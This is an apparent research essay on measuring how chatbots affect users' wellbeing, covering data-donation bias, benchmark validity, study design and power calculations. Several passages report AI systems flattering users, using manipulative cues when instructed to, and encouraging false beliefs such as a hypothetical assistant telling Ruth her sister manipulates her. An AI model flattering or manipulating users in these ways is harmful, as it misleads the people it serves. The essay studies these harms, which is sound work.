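Zhang and colleagues paid Character.AI users $4 to take a survey and another $20 to share their chat histories, but only about 21% of those surveyed shared them. Of the 139 people who qualified for *LLMs as Oracles*, 52 finished. By contrast, in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), 91.7% of 205 Swiss participants agreed to donate chatbot data for open-source AI development. They had talked to a chatbot in an experiment, and many did not regard their anonymised queries as personal. People seem much more willing to donate a few questions they asked a study's chatbot than years of private conversation.

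Better consent forms may not persuade more people to donate their data. The Swiss experiment randomly varied whether participants saw a label explaining how their data would be used and whether they had a dashboard for setting limits. Neither changed how many donated, but participants with the dashboard did use it to restrict the purpose of the donation and how long the data could be kept. With such limits, researchers studying wellbeing could lose the right to go back to a conversation once its outcome is known.

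A low donation rate does not necessarily bias the results. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used ChatGPT histories to compare established users who made a follow-up donation with others who did not. The two groups chatted about equally often, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. This suggests that donation was not strongly related to amount of use, but everyone compared already belonged to a selected group, and the two groups could still have chatted about very different things.

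With other traits held constant, the Character.AI donors were more willing than other users to disclose personal matters to chatbots and had lower wellbeing. They also used chatbots less intensively according to the paper's regression table, but more intensively according to its text.

In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 users regret a conversation. If 10% of them and 30% of the other users donate their histories, the researcher gets 50 histories with a regretted conversation and 150 without, so regret appears in 25% of donated histories, half the true rate. If all 1,000 users had answered a survey question about regret, the researcher could correct the estimate by counting each regretful donor as ten people and each of the other donors as three and a third.

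That kind of weighting corrects only for differences the survey measured. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model, which is meant to correct for unmeasured differences too. One equation predicts who donates, using facts known about everybody. Another predicts wellbeing among the donors, accounting for how unlikely each person was to donate. If the unlikely donors also have lower wellbeing than their other traits would suggest, the model treats this as evidence that something unmeasured, such as a recent crisis, affects both donation and wellbeing, and adjusts the results.

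To correct for selection convincingly, the model needs a variable that affects willingness to donate but has no direct connection with wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues predicted donation from five variables: length of experience with the platform, age, being single and two for gender. All five also appear in their equation for wellbeing, so the model has no variable that affects only donation. The correction therefore depends on an assumption about how the unmeasured influences are distributed, and the data can barely test that assumption. The correction also left out willingness to disclose and intensity of use, two of the strongest predictors of donation. I would treat the corrected results as a check on the uncorrected ones, not as proof that selection has been dealt with.

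A better study could offer a randomly chosen half of participants $20 for their chat history and the other half $60. The amount would affect who donates but, because it was assigned at random, would be unrelated to how lonely participants were beforehand. Researchers would also need to ask about other services. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 76.5% of the 408 eligible donors used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers did not collect those histories.

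### Whether being observed changes what people type

People who know that researchers will study their conversations may avoid private subjects, such as their marriages. Donated histories largely avoid this problem because people wrote most of the messages before they heard of the study. Donors can still leave conversations out, however.

Participants in the ChatGPT trial, by contrast, knew from the start that their accounts were for research. *LLMs as Oracles* cites earlier work showing that people behave quite differently with AI in experiments than in private, and gives this as a reason for collecting donated histories. The evidence is indirect, because tasks and payment also differ between experiments and private use.

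Asking participants for their chat history twice could also change the behaviour being studied. Many participants in *LLMs as Oracles* said they meant to change their habits after seeing charts of their use, so a second donation might not show how they would otherwise have used AI. To measure the effect of being observed, researchers could recruit people who agree to donate later, show them no charts, and compare what each person typed in the month before signing up with what they typed in the month after.

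## How to test a wellbeing evaluation against reports and logs

Suppose an evaluation gives Ruth's assistant 80 out of 100 for its effect on users' wellbeing. Ruth says she uses the assistant for twenty minutes a day, but her log shows fifty. The gap doesn't show whether 80 is the right score, because the assistant would have scored the same if Ruth's estimate had been exactly right.

The gap between Ruth's report and the log also doesn't show which is wrong. Both may be right, if she counted only time spent talking about her family and the log also counted help with a tax return. Agreement between them wouldn't show whether she was better off, since she could report fifty minutes correctly and still be lonelier than before.

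To validate a wellbeing evaluation, researchers need to show that its score predicts an outcome that wasn't used to build it, a property called criterion validity. If people who use assistants that score 80 are later better off than similar people who use assistants that score 40, the score contains information about wellbeing. The outcome has to be separate because a score built from thumbs-up ratings will predict those ratings even if they have nothing to do with wellbeing.

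### What researchers have checked so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a chatbot wellbeing benchmark with what later happened to real users. Researchers have mostly checked whether an automated judge agrees with people who read the same conversations.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. A judge model assessed whether each assistant showed desirable behaviours, such as asking guiding questions, and avoided undesirable ones, such as using pet names. Outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the 809 metrics, and the judge matched their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the benchmark measures "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves", and that connecting these proxies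 to outcomes is the essential next step.

Agreement was also high for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to signs of suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations. Corrected for chance, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 out of 1, and the model judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were.

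*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the SIM-VAIL paper, reports agreement of 0.73 between its automated scores and a psychiatrist's as criterion validity. But the psychiatrist rated the same simulated conversations, so the result only shows that the two assessed the text similarly. Both could rate a reply as supportive even if people who receive such replies fare no better.

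Other benchmarks are less directly tied to users' outcomes. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) uses 1,229 questions and has models acting as experts score the more subjective answers. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, lists predicting real outcomes as future work.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tested its benchmark of human-like behaviour in chatbots against the ratings of 1,101 users, and the ratings supported the benchmark. Each person talked to one of two versions of Google's Gemini, one of which had been instructed to behave in more human-like ways than the other. The benchmark rated the two versions very differently. Users also rated them differently, giving the more human-like version an average of 4 out of 5 for seeming human and the other 3.25. If you picked one person from each group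 at random, the one who had used the more human-like version would have given the higher score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

That is good evidence that the benchmark measures something users notice. But seeming human is not an effect on wellbeing. The two versions were also deliberately made very different, so the study can't show whether small differences between commercial assistants matter.

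A score can also measure an assistant's behaviour accurately but fail to predict its effect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. In discussions of public policy, a model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers told it to manipulate people, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or actions, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change.

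The same study gives a reason to be careful with simulated users. The model used manipulative cues more often with them than with the real participants, probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's scores with a later outcome in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, though the outcome was sales rather than wellbeing. The model scored 60 conversations between customers and human staff of a Chinese matchmaking service on seven qualities, and the researchers compared the scores with payment records. The overall score had a correlation of 0.27 with sales. The correlation was 0.37 for how well the staff drew out customers' needs, but only 0.02 for how well they remembered earlier parts of the conversation. Including weakly correlated qualities in the average made the overall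 score a worse predictor of sales than the best single quality.

Changing the weights raised the overall correlation to 0.35, but Chen and colleagues chose the new weights using the same 60 conversations, so the weights may work less well on others. In their earlier pilot of 14 conversations, higher scores were associated with fewer sales, largely because the pilot mixed human staff with AI agents. A wellbeing study that pools different assistants could be misleading in the same way.

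Other studies measure users' outcomes but don't test a benchmark. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks. They asked about matters such as sleep and life satisfaction at the start and end. There was no comparison group, and people often seek support when they feel unusually bad, so many would have improved anyway. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes Ash.

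*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a stronger design, in which researchers randomly assigned participants to use a wellbeing app called Flourish or to a control group. Over six weeks, feelings of belonging improved among those offered the app but changed little in the control group. This is evidence about the app, but to validate a benchmark, researchers would also have to score several apps or versions and see whether the higher-scoring ones did more good.

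### Matching evidence to claims

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on what the evaluation claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth uses assistants for fifty minutes a day | Logs from every assistant she uses | Her estimate |
| She felt calmer after a conversation | Her own report, soon afterwards | The length of the session |
| She depends on the assistant | Her reports and logs, linked | Heavy use |
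| The assistant made her lonelier | Random assignment or another causal design | Her loneliness before and after |
| A high score means that users do better | Later outcomes that nobody used to build the score | Agreement between judges |

Assessing dependence requires both reports and logs because dependence involves both what a person wants and what she does. Someone who uses an assistant for six hours a day may have a job that requires it. If a user says she wants to stop asking an assistant about her sister, and her log shows that she asked again on each of the next nine evenings, the two together are much better evidence of dependence than either alone. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a survey of ways to study people's use of AI over time, notes the risk that users may misjudge their own dependence.

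A behavioural test can help measure reliance. In their five-day trial of personalised chatbots, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues asked participants to suggest unusual uses for a household object and led them to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ones. The researchers then counted how many impossible suggestions participants accepted from the AI. This measures uncritical acceptance without relying on self-reports, though someone can accept bad suggestions without feeling that they need the assistant.

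Researchers can also test causal claims without random assignment. If a developer releases a less flattering version of an assistant in some countries a month before others, researchers can compare how users' wellbeing changes in the two groups of countries. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because researchers have to assume that wellbeing would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups.

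### How to run the study

The researchers first choose a score, and they have to do this before they see any outcomes, because otherwise they could pick whichever ranking happened to fit. In ImpactBench, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked second of ten models at avoiding undesirable behaviour when every conversation counted equally, but fourth when each underlying benchmark counted equally.

Researchers also need to score the product people use. They often test models through an API, an interface for programmers, rather than through the public chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the two using identical prompts and found that the chatbots performed systematically worse.

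A benchmark normally gives each assistant a single score. If everyone in the study uses the same assistant, that score can't predict which participants will do well. With ten assistants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Applying the benchmark's grading rules to each participant's conversations is more practical, although this tests the rules and not the ranking of assistants.

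Users influence how an assistant behaves, which makes grades of real conversations harder to interpret. A lonely person may encourage the assistant to use pet names, and the grade would then correlate with loneliness that was there from the start. The researchers therefore have to measure wellbeing at the beginning. Ideally, they would also randomly assign participants to versions of the assistant that score differently on the evaluation.

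Next, they sample sessions, including short and unremarkable ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Such logs can show what went wrong in those conversations, but not whether the same things happen in harmless ones. If an assistant flattered 80% of harmed users and 80% of everyone else, flattery would not help identify who was harmed.

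A random sample would include recipe requests and could include Ruth's four-minute conversation, which a search for long or alarming sessions would miss. The researchers can include extra sessions of a rare type and give them less weight in the totals. Chen and colleagues oversampled conversations that had led to a verified sale, which made up only 0.5% of the platform's conversations but 25 of the 60 they scored.

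When Ruth opens the assistant, she answers a prompt about what she wants and how long she means to stay. After the session, she answers another about whether she regrets the time, anything she disclosed or anything she let the assistant decide or write, and what she would otherwise have done. Because the first prompt may change her behaviour, the researchers should leave it out for a random half of participants and compare the two groups.

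Some weeks later, they ask about the same sessions again without showing people their earlier answers. *Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve users' long-term wellbeing, recommends opt-in follow-ups of this kind. Ruth might rate her regret at 1 out of 7 on the night she sends the message and at 6 once her sister has replied. The researchers should keep both ratings, because she knew different things each time.

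Many participants will drop out before the follow-up. In *Living with AI Companions*, 37% of the original participants answered the second survey about a year later. At that rate, researchers who need 420 people at the end have to recruit about 1,130. Fewer people should drop out over six weeks, but if those who fare worst are the most likely to leave, even a modest loss could hide harm.

The researchers also decide in advance which features to extract from the logs, such as the share of Ruth's personal messages that the assistant wrote or the number of sessions after midnight. If they tested 20 independent features with no connection to wellbeing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. They should leave out expressions of regret in the conversation, because the survey already measures regret and counting it again would make the logs look more informative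 than they are. Privacy rules may limit which features they can link to a person's answers.

Finally, they measure outcomes outside the conversation. *Position* suggests established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and outcomes specific to the user's decision. For Ruth, one outcome is whether she and her sister are speaking again. Using a questionnaire alone would favour regret over the log as a predictor, because a bad mood can affect both regret and reported wellbeing.

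If the user agrees, friends and relatives can provide an outcome measure that doesn't depend on her mood. Questions to them need neutral wording. The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from a form for relatives that included the question "How did their behavior or emotions change after connecting with the AI?", which assumes that something changed. Researchers could instead ask a friend of each participant, at the start and end of a study, how often the two had spoken in the past week, without mentioning AI.

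### How much a log adds

Suppose the study finds that later wellbeing has a correlation of 0.30 with regret and 0.20 with a log feature. If more regret and more of the feature went with lower wellbeing, both correlations would be negative, but reversing both scales leaves the calculation unchanged. Regret alone explains 0.30² = 9.0% of the variation in wellbeing.

The log feature alone explains 0.20² = 4.0%, but we can't simply add the two, because the measures overlap. If regret and the log feature have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, the share that they explain together is:

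R² = (0.30² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.25²)

R² = (0.09 + 0.04 − 0.03) / 0.9375 = 0.1067

The explained share therefore rises from 9.0% to about 10.7%. The difference, about 1.7 percentage points, is the log's incremental validity.

The number of people the study needs depends on the gain divided by the share that remains unexplained, which is 0.0167 / 0.8933 = 0.0187. An 80% chance of detecting one added predictor at the usual significance level requires roughly 7.85 / 0.0187, or about 420 people.

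That number is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table keeps the correlation between regret and wellbeing at 0.30 and changes the other two.

| Log and wellbeing | Log and regret | Gain in explained variation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.7 points | about 420 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 4.0 points | about 170 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 points | about 10,700 |

Halving the log's correlation with wellbeing multiplies the required sample by about 25, because most of the remaining correlation overlaps with regret. Looking for log features that capture something users can't report is therefore more useful than adding another measure of what they already know. Random measurement error would also weaken the correlations, so 420 is an optimistic sample size for a noisy log.

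Adding another source of data often improves a model only slightly. When Ahmed and colleagues added smartwatch data, including heart rate and movement, to the phone data in their model of regret, its average score rose from 0.73 to 0.74. For most purposes, that gain wouldn't justify making people wear a watch.

### Why a small gain can matter

A log feature that explains almost none of the variation in wellbeing can still identify people at risk of severe harm. Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 100,000 users suffer a severe harm, such as a delusion that makes them lose their job, and that the harm lowers their wellbeing by three standard deviations. Suppose also that the feature appears for 60 of these 100 users and for 6% of everyone else.

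| | Severe harm | No severe harm | Risk of severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 60 | 5,994 | 1 in 101 |
| Feature absent | 40 | 93,906 | 1 in 2,349 |

People with the feature are about 23 times as likely to suffer the harm as people without it. But the feature explains only about 0.005% of the variation in wellbeing across all users, because nearly everyone in both groups is unharmed. An evaluator who judged the feature only by the gain in explained variation would discard it.

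The 420-person study would probably not find this feature. If it drew its participants at random, it would have a 66% chance of including nobody with the severe harm. Researchers would need about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of including even one, and one case isn't enough to learn much from. They would do better to find people who have suffered the harm, through clinics or support groups, and compare their logs with those of similar users who haven't.

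About 99% of people with the feature are not severely harmed, so the feature would be a poor reason to close anyone's account. It might justify making the assistant agree less readily, or having the developer ask someone to study such conversations with the users' permission.

### When score, regret and log disagree

The table gives a first interpretation of each combination of an assistant's benchmark score, a user's later regret and the features of her log. Outcomes from outside the conversation can then support or undermine that interpretation.

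| Score | Regret | Log | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | Harmless | The assistant did no harm, or all three missed it | Outcomes outside the conversation |
| Good | High | Harmless | Bad luck, learned guilt or harm that the log features missed | What she would have done instead |
| Good | High | Harmful | The benchmark missed a real problem | Whether it tests this situation |
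| Good | Low | Harmful | She hasn't noticed the harm, or the record is misleading | The full text and a later outcome |
| Poor | Low | Harmless | The benchmark is too strict, or tests situations she never meets | How common those situations are |
| Poor | Low | Harmful | She hasn't noticed the harm, or the judges share an error | A human reading of the text |
| Poor | High | Harmless | The log features missed what the benchmark detects | The benchmark's failed cases |
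| Poor | High | Harmful | The assistant probably did harm | What a comparison group shows |

The benchmark could still be right in the fifth row. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their scenarios as stress tests and warn against reading the failure rates as estimates for ordinary use. An assistant could fail the stress tests often without ever harming someone who only asks it for recipes.

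In the sixth row, the benchmark and the log agree with each other but not with the user. Their agreement is weaker evidence against her report if the same language model graded the simulated conversations and her real ones, because it may have made the same mistake in both. For example, a model that treats every firm recommendation as a threat to autonomy would mark down both.

Low regret combined with a log of harmful assistant behaviour is the hardest pattern to interpret. Suppose Ruth's log shows the assistant repeatedly telling her that her sister is manipulating her, and Ruth says she regrets nothing. She may have come to believe something false. Her sister may really be manipulative, which the assistant couldn't know but Ruth could. Or Ruth may have found the assistant's opinion silly and kept talking because it was a relief to complain.

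Asking her what she believed and what she did afterwards could rule out the last explanation. Choosing between the others requires information from outside the conversation. If there isn't any, the evaluator should record the case as unresolved.

With data from many users, researchers can test whether logged behaviour they class as harmful predicts worse outcomes. Among people who report little regret, they can compare those whose logs show such behaviour with those whose logs look ordinary, matching the groups on wellbeing at the start. If the first group later has fewer friends or lower wellbeing, their logs probably contained a warning that their reports lacked. If the two groups fare equally well, and the study was large enough to detect a difference, the researchers should reconsider what they class as harmful.

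### Is it paternalistic to overrule a satisfied user?

Ruth is an adult, and she says that the assistant helped her. An evaluator who concludes from her log that it harmed her seems to claim to know what is good for her better than she does. This objection is serious because benchmarks contain contestable judgements about how people ought to live. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that no notion of flourishing is universally accepted. On four of their metrics, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the metric.

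Users value some of the behaviour that benchmarks penalise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of flattery and excessive agreement by ChatGPT. About 10% of the discussions were positive. Some people described emotional support in hard times or a place to explore ideas without being judged, and one defended validation as healing for people with trauma or severe depression. These accounts don't show that the validation helped in the long run, but an evaluator who has never met these users has no obvious right to dismiss the accounts.

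Ruth knows better than anyone whether she felt comforted and how much comfort matters to her, but that doesn't make her the authority on whether her sister is plotting against her or whether she would have been less lonely without the assistant. Disagreeing with her about those is no more paternalistic than telling her that she used it for fifty minutes. Her satisfaction also doesn't show whether the message hurt her sister.

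Researchers can also use Ruth's own standards instead of the benchmark's. At the start of the study, they could ask what would make her think the assistant had been bad for her. She might say "if I stopped talking to my family". If she has stopped six weeks later, they can point to the conflict with her earlier view without deciding how she should live. She may reply that she changed her mind for good reasons, which is possible but harder to accept if the assistant spent those weeks arguing for the change.

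A developer can also judge that an assistant harmed someone without interfering with her use of it. The developer could tell Ruth what it found and leave the choice to her. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with 45 frequent chatbot users. For two weeks, a browser extension flagged problems such as flattery or overconfidence beneath the chatbot's answers, without blocking anything. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this awareness did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour.

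The warnings may have been too weak to change habits, or people may have understood them and preferred to carry on. A defender of Ruth's autonomy should be content with the second explanation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask participants after each warning whether they wanted to change what they were doing, and then check whether they changed it.

A developer who leaves the choice to users still has to decide how the assistant behaves by default, and a default that flatters people is as much a choice made for them as one that doesn't. Where the disagreement is about values, such as whether a grown woman should enjoy being called "darling" by software, leaving the choice to users seems right, and the developer could offer a setting. The case for doing so is much weaker when a user is content because of a false belief that the assistant encouraged, particularly if she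 is about to act on it.
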